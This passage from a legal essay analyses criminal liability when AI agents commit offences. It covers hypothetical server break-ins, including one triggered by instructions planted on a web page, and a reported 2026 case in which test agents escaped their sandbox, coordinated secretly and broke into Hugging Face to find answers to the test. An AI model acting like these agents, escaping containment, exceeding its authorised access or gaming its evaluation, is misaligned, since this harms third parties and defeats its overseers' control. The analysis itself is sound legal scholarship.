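Peterson and Nolette say that in both cases the humans were at worst negligent, which is not enough for these offences. They do not think prosecutors can get around this by holding people liable for the AI agent's conduct, since American courts generally require some personal fault before sending anyone to prison. Prosecutors also cannot easily rely on the AI agent's own intent. It has none in the usual sense, and if the law treated it as having intent, its reasons might be impossible to establish.

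They are right about the start of each case. If nobody knew about the false codes or the spoofing, nobody committed these crimes knowingly. But the hospital's position gets worse with time. Suppose receipts rise by a fifth while the number of patients stays the same, and the finance director suspects false billing but tells staff not to look into it. That is a good case of wilful blindness. The hospital also sends new invoices every day, so what the director learns in June can prove knowledge of the fraud in July. The shop owner's case involves a single break-in, so there is no later offence that the owner could be shown to have known about.

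Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn for now to civil statutes, some of which allow double or triple damages. They also suggest that legislatures could lower the mental element of some crimes to negligence. Eventually, they think, jurors familiar with AI agents may find that people in these cases acted "knowingly". If everybody learns that billing agents often cheat, more hospital managers will know of the danger, and juries can take account of that. But awareness of a general danger is only awareness of a risk, and a jury that treated it as knowledge would be changing the offence.

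### Objective standards in place of intention

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI programs, which do not have intentions as humans do. They propose that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence or civil claim would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, they would hold the people who design, maintain and implement the program to a standard of reasonableness.

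Ayres and Balkin argue that subjective standards, which depend on what a person actually thought, exist to protect human liberty. If people could be punished for speech that merely turned out to be threatening, for instance, they might avoid saying things that are lawful and valuable. An AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply a subjective standard to it.

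This is a strong argument for compensation and regulation, and Ayres and Balkin's two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly about civil liability. The argument is much weaker for serious crimes, because the defendant is a human being, such as the shop owner, who could lose their liberty. The threat of prison for an honest mistake could also deter people from using AI agents for lawful work. Ayres and Balkin themselves recognise that people who write prompts have intentions, and would largely keep the ordinary rules of defamation for those who publish what a model produces.

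Presumed intention has also caused problems in criminal courts. Parliament provided in 1967 that English juries need not infer intention merely because a result was the natural and probable consequence of an act. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the United States Supreme Court held that a judge had violated the defendant's rights by telling jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors might have thought the defendant had to disprove intent. Ayres and Balkin apply their presumption to programs, but using it to convict a program's owner would be unfair to the owner in the same way.

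Another of their principles is that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. That seems right, but it does not require an objective standard here. If the owner had asked a human assistant to find out the prices, and the assistant had unexpectedly broken into the server, the owner would not be guilty of unauthorised access either. The difference is that with an AI agent there is no guilty assistant to prosecute.

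Unlike Ayres and Balkin, Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. These factors could help a court describe what happened at 3 a.m., but they would not by themselves prove what the owner intended, because an AI agent could plan a break-in that came as a complete surprise to its owner.

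Objective standards would better suit a separate offence of running an AI agent without working safeguards, like the one modelled on Germany's intoxication offence, as long as the penalty was modest.

### Version A: no warning sign

In version A, the owner asked what a competitor would charge next season and had no reason to expect a break-in. The owner did not want unauthorised access, had no plan to resort to it and did not regard it as virtually certain. The owner also suspected nothing, so was not wilfully blind. The owner is therefore not guilty of unauthorised access in either country.

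A prosecutor might point out that the owner asked for information that competitors usually keep secret. Yet businesses often estimate each other's prices from catalogues, trade fairs and past seasons, so the request has an obvious lawful meaning. Giving the AI agent the shop's stored passwords may have been unwise, but the agent used a different password that had leaked online. Even if a jury thought the owner was careless, carelessness is not enough for either offence.

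The deployer may know more than the owner. Suppose a software company runs the AI agent as a service for small shops, and thirty other customers have reported similar break-ins. The company's managers would have a warning comparable to Knoller's, and continuing without new safeguards could well be reckless. Recklessness would not make them guilty of unauthorised access, which requires intention and knowledge. The more serious British offence of impairing a computer can cover people who are reckless about the damage, but only if they know their actions are unauthorised.

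The answer would change if the deployer wanted the break-ins. If the managers knew that the AI agent usually entered private servers when prices were not public, and advertised the service as a way to get "prices your rivals don't publish", a jury could infer that unauthorised access was part of the product, and the owner's innocence would not protect the managers.

The developer is further removed from the break-in than the deployer. On the bare facts of version A, it is not guilty either, because it built a general-purpose model and had no particular reason to expect this break-in. Test results showing occasional password theft would be evidence of recklessness, but a prosecutor would face the same obstacle as with the deployer. Those results would put the developer at greater legal risk if a break-in killed someone, because manslaughter does not require an intention to enter a computer.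 Even then, an English prosecutor relying on gross negligence would have to prove a serious and obvious risk of death, and a test report about stolen price lists would not be enough.

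## The AI agent as instrument, innocent agent or offender

In version C, a stranger planted text on a web page that steered the shop owner's AI agent to the competitor's server. The agent entered the server, which the stranger wanted and the owner did not. The stranger never accessed the server personally, so convicting the stranger requires a rule that attributes the agent's conduct to them.

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models for crimes involving AI, and most later writers start from them. In the first, a person uses the machine to commit a crime, as they might use an innocent person. In the second, a person is liable for a crime they did not plan because it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. In the third, the machine itself is the offender.

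### Crime through an innocent agent

When someone gets an innocent person to carry out a forbidden act, the law treats the instigator as the offender. In the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, which Krook discusses, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. She did not know the apple was poisoned, so she committed no crime, and the husband was guilty of murdering the child. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in an Australian barristers' journal, gives more everyday examples, such as an adult who induces a young child to do the forbidden act and a smuggler who sends drugs by airline.

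Innocent agency attributes the agent's act to the person who uses the agent, but that person must still have the mens rea of the offence. The husband had to intend to kill, and the same requirement applies to someone who uses an AI agent. A prosecutor therefore cannot rely on innocent agency against the owner in version A, who had no guilty intention or knowledge.

Treating the AI agent as an instrument or innocent agent works well against people who set out to commit a crime. Krook cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese hackers had tricked its model Claude into attacking about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. Claude did most of the work, but the hackers chose to attack and knew they had no permission.

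### Tool or innocent agent

Hallevy's first model treats the AI system as an innocent agent. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, objects that an innocent agent must be a person. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers crimes committed "through another person", whether or not that person is criminally responsible, and software is not a person. Coco would treat the human as committing the crime directly, using the AI system as an instrument. He adds that the distinction makes little difference, because the human is a perpetrator either way.

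Whether an AI agent is called an innocent agent or a tool usually makes no difference, but the wording of an offence can make it matter. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is liable for causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the forbidden act. A prosecutor who called the AI agent an innocent agent could lose because it is not a person, while one who called it a tool would not need that rule. US federal law avoids the problem by punishing anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if they did it directly. An owner who wanted the break-in could not escape the American charge by saying that the AI agent had accessed the server.

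Calling an AI agent a tool also helps an English prosecutor, because the owner has then used a computer, which is what the *Computer Misuse Act* punishes. In *Bignell*, the police officers had asked a human operator to look something up. If an AI agent is like that operator, its owner has merely made a request.

The label matters again if the intermediary understands what is happening. If the wife had learned about the poison and still given the child the apple, she would have been a murderer, and her husband could have argued that her free choice had caused the death. AI agents often write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the owner orders the break-in, and the AI agent writes in its log, "This server is private and entering it is probably illegal, but the task requires the prices." The owner's lawyer might argue that the AI agent knew the break-in was probably illegal and made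 its own choice. A court that regards the AI agent as a tool can reject this argument immediately. This would also avoid the absurd result that users become safer from prosecution as their AI agents get better at recognising crimes.

"Tool" is therefore the better description, although it can mislead. Hallevy says in *I, Robot- I, Criminal* that robots used as mere tools did not really differ from screwdrivers, cars or telephones. But people generally know what a screwdriver will do, and they may not know what an AI agent will do. If the owner wanted the break-in, calling the agent a tool makes clear that the break-in was the owner's act, but it is not evidence that the owner wanted it.

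### Crimes that nobody planned

Hallevy's second model borrows from American accomplice law. Two men plan a burglary, and one unexpectedly attacks the householder. In some states the other is guilty of the attack too, if it was a natural and probable consequence of the crime he meant to assist. In *People v. Prettyman* (1996), the Supreme Court of California held that the judge must identify that original crime for the jury. Otherwise, jurors could convict someone for assisting unspecified wrongdoing that ended in a killing.

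Giannini's doctoral dissertation, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, separates three situations in which Hallevy's model might apply. A programmer who had no criminal aim is not liable if they took proper care, but the case is one of negligence if they were careless. If the programmer designed the system to commit one crime and it committed another, the programmer may also be liable for the unplanned crime.

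The model is therefore of no use against a blameless person, and it adds little to the law of negligence when the person was merely careless. Bar News compares it to manslaughter by criminal negligence, which is already an offence. The model would not help a prosecutor in a case of unauthorised access, because that offence requires more than negligence.

Suppose instead that the owner orders the AI agent to copy the price list, and it also wipes the competitor's accounts, which the owner did not plan. Even here the accomplice rule fits badly, because it makes one person answer for another person's crime. Coco finds the same problem in "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed. Its widest form covers foreseeable crimes outside a group's common plan, but somebody must still have committed them. If a machine did the unplanned act and nobody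 had the required mental state, there is no further crime for the group's members to share.

The prosecutor would do better to examine the owner's own state of mind about the wiped accounts. An owner who ordered a break-in knows it is unauthorised, so a charge of recklessly impairing a computer would depend on whether the owner realised the AI agent might do damage.

English law would not support a broader rule. Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985) to suggest that a user is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. But the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that this line of cases was wrong. Foreseeing an accomplice's crime is now only evidence that the accused intended to assist or encourage it. In 2018, California's legislature also abolished the natural and probable consequences rule for murder.

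### Helping something that cannot commit a crime

Accomplice liability depends on another person's crime. Suppose an employee of the competitor notices the shop's AI agent trying passwords and, out of spite towards the boss, turns off the lock that would have kept it out. The employee has never heard of the shop owner, who expected no break-in. The employee has helped the agent, but software cannot commit an offence, and the owner has not committed one either, so a charge of aiding and abetting unauthorised access would fail.

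English courts sometimes convict a helper even when the main actor is not guilty. In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer sent a worker out in a tractor with a badly maintained trailer coupling. The trailer came loose and killed somebody. The jury acquitted the worker, but the employer's conviction stood because the worker had committed the actus reus (the forbidden act). This reasoning applies only when a person committed that act. The prosecutor would do better to charge the spiteful employee as a direct offender, because the *Computer Misuse Act* also covers someone who uses a computer with intent to enable unauthorised access.

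Whether complicity applies depends on who performs the final act. In one of Coco's examples, a software engineer working for a state designs a social media algorithm to promote content that incites violence against a minority, and riots follow. The rioters are people who commit crimes, so the engineer can be guilty of instigating them. In another, an intelligence officer oversees a profiling system, knowing that it is biased and open to misuse, and the government uses it to round people up. The officer may be guilty of aiding and abetting. However, the International Criminal Court's statute requires the accused to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough.

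In Coco's example, by contrast, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon destroys a school. Commanders can be responsible for crimes that their subordinates commit, but a weapon is not a subordinate and does not commit crimes. The general may still be guilty as a direct perpetrator, depending on the court. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge.

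Complicity also fails when an AI system encourages the crime. Krook thinks that a human who had said what the chatbot Sarai said to Jaswant Singh Chail would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Very little encouragement is needed. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the court considered that a man who answers "oh goody" when told of a plan to kill his wife has given enough. Sarai could not be an accessory because it was not a person. Its developer could be an accessory only with the required mental state, and a general wish to keep users chatting is not an intention to encourage treason.

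### AI agents that hire people

Innocent agency applies much more naturally when a human being performs the final act. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. In February 2026, one AI agent advertised for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

An AI agent could divide a terrorist attack into harmless-looking errands and pay one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, a third to rent storage space and a fourth to get tickets for a big match. Krook calls people who take such jobs "taskers". A tasker who knows only about the backpack has no mens rea. But one who is offered ten times the normal fee, suspects a crime and deliberately asks no questions may be wilfully blind.

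The first of the three scenarios in Krook's introduction is the pyramid scheme that began with "make me lots of money", for which the AI agent hires taskers to register a company and run meetings. Krook clears the user and the developer. But a user who had no warning and later finds out about the scheme has a guilty mind from then on if they let it run and keep collecting the money. The taskers' liability depends on what they knew. A tasker who filled in a registration form for a flat fee is probably innocent, but one who ran the weekly meetings and heard where the money really came from probably knew the facts that made the scheme criminal. Believing that pyramid schemes were legal would not be a defence.

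In the second scenario, an anonymous user hides behind a proxy or a shell company. A user who ordered a crime is guilty even if the police never find them, so Krook confuses guilt with proof by marking this user as not liable. The taskers may be the only people the police can identify, and Krook expects a strong incentive to hold them responsible. Courts should resist it where the taskers did not know what they were part of. The taskers may also have useful evidence, since the AI agent might have told them what its user wanted. Courts should treat that evidence cautiously, because the AI agent's account of its instructions could be wrong.

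In the third scenario, a user tells a team of AI agents to commit a crime, and the team recruits more AI agents, which hire taskers. The extra layers do not protect the user. If the taskers know nothing, the user commits the crime through innocent agents. If a tasker knows what is happening, the tasker is a principal offender and the user is liable as an accessory. Conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, so the user can conspire with a tasker who knowingly joins the plan, but not with the AI agents, however many there are.

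The result changes if the user gave a lawful instruction and the crime emerged from the AI agents' interactions. Krook thinks this becomes more likely as systems grow, because AI agents that are safe individually can behave differently together. The user lacks mens rea, as in the first scenario, and perhaps no developer could have foreseen the crime, especially if the agents run on models from different companies. Krook proposes new offences, including strict liability for some risks that are common knowledge.

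### Company liability

Developers and deployers are usually companies, which have no minds of their own. American federal courts hold a company guilty under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of their work and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in *New York Central* (1909), a case about illegal railway rebates. It reasoned that if a corporation can "level mountains, fill up valleys, lay down iron tracks", it can also intend to do so.

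Krook explains that English law traditionally required the guilty person to be senior enough to represent the company's "controlling mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket charged the full price for washing powder advertised at a discount. Tesco escaped conviction because the fault lay with a branch manager, who was too junior to count as the company.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made it easier to prosecute organisations. An organisation is guilty if a senior manager commits one of the listed economic crimes while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, so the term can include people well below the board. The list includes fraud and bribery but not unauthorised access to a computer. A government bill introduced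 in 2025 proposed extending the rule to all offences.

The American test covers employees much further down the hierarchy, but both tests attribute a human being's crime to the company. Suppose that in version A nobody at the deployer wanted or knew about the break-in. Then there is no guilty employee or senior manager whose crime could be attributed to the company. Calling the AI agent an "employee" would not change this, because an employee must also have the mens rea.

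American prosecutors can sometimes combine what different employees know. Gervais and Nay cite *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which accepted this "collective knowledge" approach. The deployer's support staff might know that the AI agent uses leaked passwords, while the deployer's lawyers know that customers have no permission to enter their competitors' servers. Together they know about the unauthorised access, even if no single person does. But all of that knowledge still belongs to human beings, and the combined knowledge of several innocent people does not amount to an intention to break in.

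A company could also have almost no humans in it. According to Gervais and Nay, the law in several American states allows an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company committed fraud, prosecutors might not find anyone inside it with a guilty mind under either test. They would then have to look at the people who set it up, who might have intended an honest business.

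### The machine as offender

Hallevy's third model would make the AI system a defendant. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy (2015) writes that perhaps the law should not impose criminal liability on machines, but unless it changes its basic definitions, "this odd consequence is inevitable".

Hallevy's argument, as Giannini explains it, goes through the elements of a crime in turn. He rejects the requirement of a willed bodily movement, so almost anything a machine physically does can be an act. He defines awareness as taking in facts through the senses and combining them into a general picture. A robot guard that detects a movement, asks who is there and checks the answer against its records does both. For intention, he relies on a presumption that someone who acts while foreseeing a result as highly probable intends it. An AI system can calculate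 probabilities and act on them, so Hallevy concludes that it can intend results.

Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor take a more moderate position. Giannini reports that they too drop the requirement of a willed bodily movement and use the presumption about foreseen results. But they also require the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility, so a system that met the definitions of act and intention would not automatically be a responsible offender.

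Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch offer an argument that does not depend on what goes on inside the machine. They think criminal guilt lies in behaviour that shows insufficient regard for the interests the law protects. A company can show such disregard through its procedures for gathering information and making decisions. An AI system also gathers information and selects actions, so its behaviour could show disregard in the same sense. They nevertheless conclude that less disruptive legal changes would be better than punishing AI.

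Hallevy's argument about intention is the weakest part of this case. It relies on a presumption that people use to infer what another person intended, having already assumed that the person has a mind, so it cannot show that a machine has one. *Sandstrom v. Montana* established that American jurors may not treat such a presumption as binding even against human defendants.

Abbott and Sarch avoid this difficulty, but their comparison with companies is imperfect because when a company shows disregard for safety, people made the relevant decisions and could have made better ones. Giannini makes the related point that an AI system programmed to commit a crime may do so only because its creator made that possible.

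Gervais and Nay accept that AI agents can appear to act intentionally. In their experiments, AI agents kept pursuing their goal through a series of setbacks in all fifty trials, sometimes switching programming languages to get around an obstacle. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents also invented spending limits. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat such conduct as intentional for particular purposes, such as binding a company to a contract its AI agent negotiated. They reject criminal guilt for the AI agent itself because punishment requires something that people can meaningfully blame and sanction.

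The strongest objection to treating an AI agent as an offender is that it is hard to punish. It has no money to pay a fine. Bar News doubts that destroying a robot would resemble a death sentence unless the robot had a will to live. Krook adds that if a court punishes one copy of a model, the user can open a new window and start another. Punishing the whole model would also affect all the copies that did nothing wrong.

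Giannini considers whether punishment might still deter AI agents. If an agent could own assets and weigh costs against benefits, a large enough fine might deter it from committing a crime. But a developer that can train an agent to respond to fines can also train it not to break into servers, without waiting for a trial.

The art project *Random Darknet Shopper* shows how little convicting a program would add. Its creators gave a program a weekly budget in bitcoin to buy random items from an illegal online market, and in 2014 it bought ecstasy pills. The Swiss police seized the program's computer and the purchases but prosecuted nobody. Convicting the program would not have protected the public any further, and if anybody deserved punishment, it was the people who set it up to buy from that market.

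### Insanity and intoxication for software

If an AI system can be guilty of an offence, it should presumably also have defences. In *Negative Fault Elements and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a chapter of his 2015 book, Hallevy describes defences as the negative side of fault, meaning what should *not* be in the offender's mind. He extends defences such as insanity, intoxication and loss of self-control to AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) also raises the question of whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity, or one infected by a virus something like coercion or intoxication.

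Suppose the shop's AI agent fabricates a belief that the competitor has given the shop permission to log in, and records it in its log. If software could have mens rea, this would resemble the delusion in version E, and the AI agent would not need an insanity defence because it would not know that the access was unauthorised. The fabrication matters more for the human user, because an owner who read the log and honestly believed it would also lack guilty knowledge.

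The English distinction between internal and external causes would matter again if an AI agent malfunctioned. A flaw in the model that made it confuse two companies' servers would be an internal cause, so the plea would be insanity. If a power surge had corrupted its memory, the cause would be external, and the agent could plead automatism and seek an outright acquittal. For people, the distinction at least lets courts supervise someone whose condition could recur. With software, an engineer should find and repair the fault in either case, and can do so without a verdict.

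Planted instructions, as in version C, are harder to classify. Hypnosis may be the closest comparison, because the instruction comes from outside and the AI agent carries it out as though it were its own task. The *Model Penal Code* treats conduct under hypnosis as involuntary. Planted instructions also resemble a spiked drink, but that comparison would not secure an acquittal in England. In *R v Kingston* (1994), a man said that somebody had secretly drugged him before he indecently assaulted a boy. The House of Lords held that involuntary intoxication is no defence if the accused still had the necessary intention. An AI agent that carefully planned its way into the server would be in the same position. Duress does not apply, because nobody has threatened the AI agent with death or serious injury.

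None of these defences seems to protect an AI agent from anything. A person who pleads insanity or automatism may avoid prison and the stigma of a conviction, but an AI agent has no liberty to lose, and whether a court calls it guilty or insane makes no difference to it.

Only the humans and companies behind an AI agent could benefit from an insanity defence for it. If a company's liability depended on its AI agent's guilt, the company's lawyers could plead that the agent was insane. That defence would be stronger the more poorly the company had built or maintained the agent.

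### Version C: the planted instruction

Suppose the planted text contained the leaked password and an instruction that any AI agent searching for prices should use it to log in to the competitor's server. The owner asked a lawful question and did not know about the text, so is not guilty, for the same reasons as in version A. The AI agent is not guilty because it is not a person.

The stranger is guilty in England because they made a computer perform a function by putting the text online, intending to enable access they knew was unauthorised. The prosecutor can base the whole charge on the moment of posting, so it makes no difference if the stranger was asleep when the AI agent read the page or had never heard of the shop.

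The American charge depends on what happened at 3 a.m. The stranger wilfully caused the AI agent to enter the server and copy the price list. That is enough under the federal rule on causing an act, even though the stranger may never have seen the list, because the AI agent delivered it to the owner. The AI agent was the stranger's tool for this purpose, although it belonged to someone else. The owner, who set it to work without knowing what it would read, was in much the same position as the wife with the apple.

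Coco reaches a similar result for a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals. The enemy's soldiers deploy the system without knowing about the change. If corrupting the data counts as an attack, Coco treats the specialist as a direct perpetrator, much as if the specialist had pulled a trigger.

The stranger's intention has to extend to the break-in. If the text only told AI agents that read it to ignore their safety rules, and this agent then found the server and the password on its own, the stranger may have expected some other kind of mischief. If the text was a joke telling AI agents to answer in rhyme, and it confused this agent into entering the server, the stranger did not intend that access.

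A company that knew the AI agent it deployed was easy to hijack in this way would be reckless at most, unless someone whose state of mind is attributed to the company intended such break-ins and knew they were unauthorised.

Owners could also falsely blame a planted instruction, or plant one themselves. An owner who posts the instruction on an obscure page and then sends the AI agent to read it has the same guilty mind as the stranger, and so is also guilty. An honest owner does not have to prove who wrote the instruction. If the jury thinks a stranger may have planted it without the owner's knowledge, it must acquit the owner, even if the police never find the stranger.

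## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

OpenAI built the models behind the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, deployed them and gave them their task, so it was their developer, deployer and user. No outsider planted instructions for the agents. OpenAI therefore cannot say, as a company in the shop owner's case might, that a separate deployer or user was in charge.

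### The test and the intrusion

The AI agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test ran in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. For the test, the company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to see what the models could do without them. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the research model did most of it.

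OpenAI wanted the AI agents to solve each task by finding the weakness themselves, but they looked for the answers elsewhere. On 8 July some of them reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

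Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, and a day later OpenAI staff connected the company's own AI agents with the break-in.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a civil suit filed in November, gives a different version, in which OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring but less for criminal liability, because in both versions the company found out after the intrusion was over.

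### The earlier signs

OpenAI's staff had noticed trouble several times before 11 July:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an AI agent exchanging messages with others through shared internal software, and saw AI agents using the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
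| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the shared software | Staff took it offline, revoked the AI agents' credentials and began to add restrictions |
| 7 July | OpenAI mentions no new sign | Staff resumed the security evaluations |

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But a court would have to separate what staff saw at the time from what investigators learned later. On 26 May, for example, AI agents working on an unrelated task found six Hugging Face login tokens that had leaked online and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion.

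That episode could be a prosecutor's best evidence of a warning, since it involved the same victim and the same sort of conduct, but it counts only if somebody knew about it before July. OpenAI says a team saw unauthorised internet use around that time, but does not say the team saw anyone's Hugging Face account being misused.

### Automatism and prior fault

According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Automatism concerns a different kind of control, the accused's control over their own body. The people who launched the test, answered the alerts and restarted the evaluations were awake and acting voluntarily. Diminished capacity does not arise either, because nothing suggests that any of them had a mental disorder, and the word "hyperfocused" describes the software rather than them.

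Nobody needs to plead automatism, so the rule that prior fault defeats that plea does not come into play. The reasoning in *Decina*, where a driver knew he had seizures, is still useful for deciding whether anybody was reckless. By 7 July AI agents had used the internet without permission and taken over an internal system, and OpenAI then restarted the same kind of test.

The comparison is not exact. Decina was taking medication for his epilepsy, but he knew he could have a seizure at any time. OpenAI's staff spent two days closing the gaps they had found, and may have thought this had dealt with the danger. If Decina's doctor had changed his medication and told him he could safely drive, and he had then had a seizure of a completely different type, many jurors would have called it bad luck. The AI agents likewise escaped by a new route, through a flaw nobody at OpenAI knew about.

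The prosecutor would reply that the staff had watched the system repeatedly find new ways around obstacles, so fixing the latest gap should not have reassured them. This is a good argument that another escape was foreseeable. Foreseeing a break-in at another company requires a further inference, because an AI agent that gets online might only look something up. That inference is easy to draw here because OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software and had removed safeguards that might have restrained them.

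### Intention under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The external elements of the American offence are probably not hard to prove. The AI agents obtained information from Hugging Face's servers without its consent, and a court could treat the agents as OpenAI's tools. Hugging Face's later cooperation with OpenAI does not amount to permission at the time of the intrusion.

The prosecutor must then prove that somebody intended the access. OpenAI did intend its AI agents to break into computers, but only into targets it had set up for the purpose, which is lawful. A prosecutor might cite the rule that a man who tries to shoot one person dead and kills another is guilty of murder, because the law transfers his intention to the actual victim. That rule doesn't fit here because the man intended a crime and OpenAI did not. Even if OpenAI supervised the agents badly, that would not mean it intended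 the intrusion.

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press story of 24 September, quotes Kiran Raj, a lawyer and former senior Justice Department official who takes much the same view. Raj thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended these hacks. He also expects prosecutors to find it hard to attribute an AI agent's intention to its company.

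Raj is right on the published facts, but the answer could change if a researcher had looked at the logs on 12 July, seen AI agents reading Hugging Face's private files, and left the run going because the results were fascinating. OpenAI's account mentions no such researcher, but anyone who did this would have known about the continuing access while there was still time to stop it. A jury might infer that the researcher wanted the access to continue, although the defence would say that failing to stop a program is an omission.

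Wilful blindness does not apply here, because it requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, and the responders investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The advice to let the June run continue may have been poor, but the people who gave it had looked at what was happening.

### Recklessness and section 1030(a)(5)(B)

The evidence for recklessness is much stronger. Michael Zweiback, who used to run the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He said prosecutors would have to consider making an example of the company if an escaped AI agent did substantial damage. He does not name the statutes in the article.

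Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. Someone who breaks into a payroll server to read salary records and recklessly crashes it meets both requirements. OpenAI's staff may have been reckless about whether any access would happen, but the provision does not cover that.

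The neighbouring provisions would not help a prosecutor. Section 1030(a)(5)(C) requires no fault as to the damage, but the accused must still access the computer intentionally. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require access, but the accused must knowingly transmit something such as code or a command and intend the damage. In Britain, a charge of impairing a computer would fail for a similar reason, because the accused must know that the act is unauthorised.

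If Congress had made it a crime to cause unauthorised access recklessly, a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody had seen the risk. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. A civil claimant can leave both possibilities open, but the difference could decide a criminal trial, because someone who missed the signs, rather than seeing and ignoring them, would be at most negligent.

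OpenAI could defend the risk by saying that it has to know what its models can do before it decides how to restrain them. Few people would object to the testing itself, so the argument would be about precautions. Giving very persistent software a task it may be unable to complete is a little like telling an employee to succeed by any means. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that AI agents discussed on their improvised message board.

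In an experiment after the intrusion, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software accompanying its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. Because of that timing, the result is better evidence about what staff should do in the next test than about what they knew in July, though a prosecutor would call these measures an easy precaution.

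Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered the Associated Press a simpler comparison: someone who keeps a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what it does, even if they meant no harm. Nelson was not sure that the models were like a tiger in an unlocked cage, and OpenAI did have containment measures, which staff had repaired shortly before the models got out. His comparison explains why people blame the company. It does not contradict Raj, because a careless tiger-keeper does not intend an attack.

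### What the company knew and what each person knew

By 7 July, OpenAI's staff collectively knew about several problems. The team in May had seen unauthorised internet use. The responders in June knew that AI agents in an ExploitGym run were passing messages and probing the network, and those in July knew about the takeover of the shared software. Anyone who knew all of this had good reason to expect another escape, but someone who knew only about the takeover might have thought it was an ordinary software flaw that colleagues had fixed.

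OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the message board or its significance at the time. If that is true, they did not consciously disregard the danger it revealed. Someone else may have, but a prosecutor would have to identify that person and prove what they had read or heard.

The "collective knowledge" approach would let an American prosecutor combine what each team knew, but that would still amount to knowledge of a risk, which falls short of an intention to enter Hugging Face's servers. If the teams failed to share what they knew, that would be a fault in how the company was organised, which is closer to negligence than to intention.

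The decision to restart on 7 July deserves more attention than the on-call staff's advice against stopping the June run. The staff are the easiest people to blame, much as Rafaela Vasquez was after the crash in Tempe, but they gave that advice eight days before anyone found the takeover. By 7 July the company had much better evidence of danger. OpenAI mentions the restart decision in one sentence and does not identify who made it.

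### Similar disclosures by other companies

The Associated Press story also covers disclosures by three of OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for an incident in which one of its models got onto the internet and hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure.

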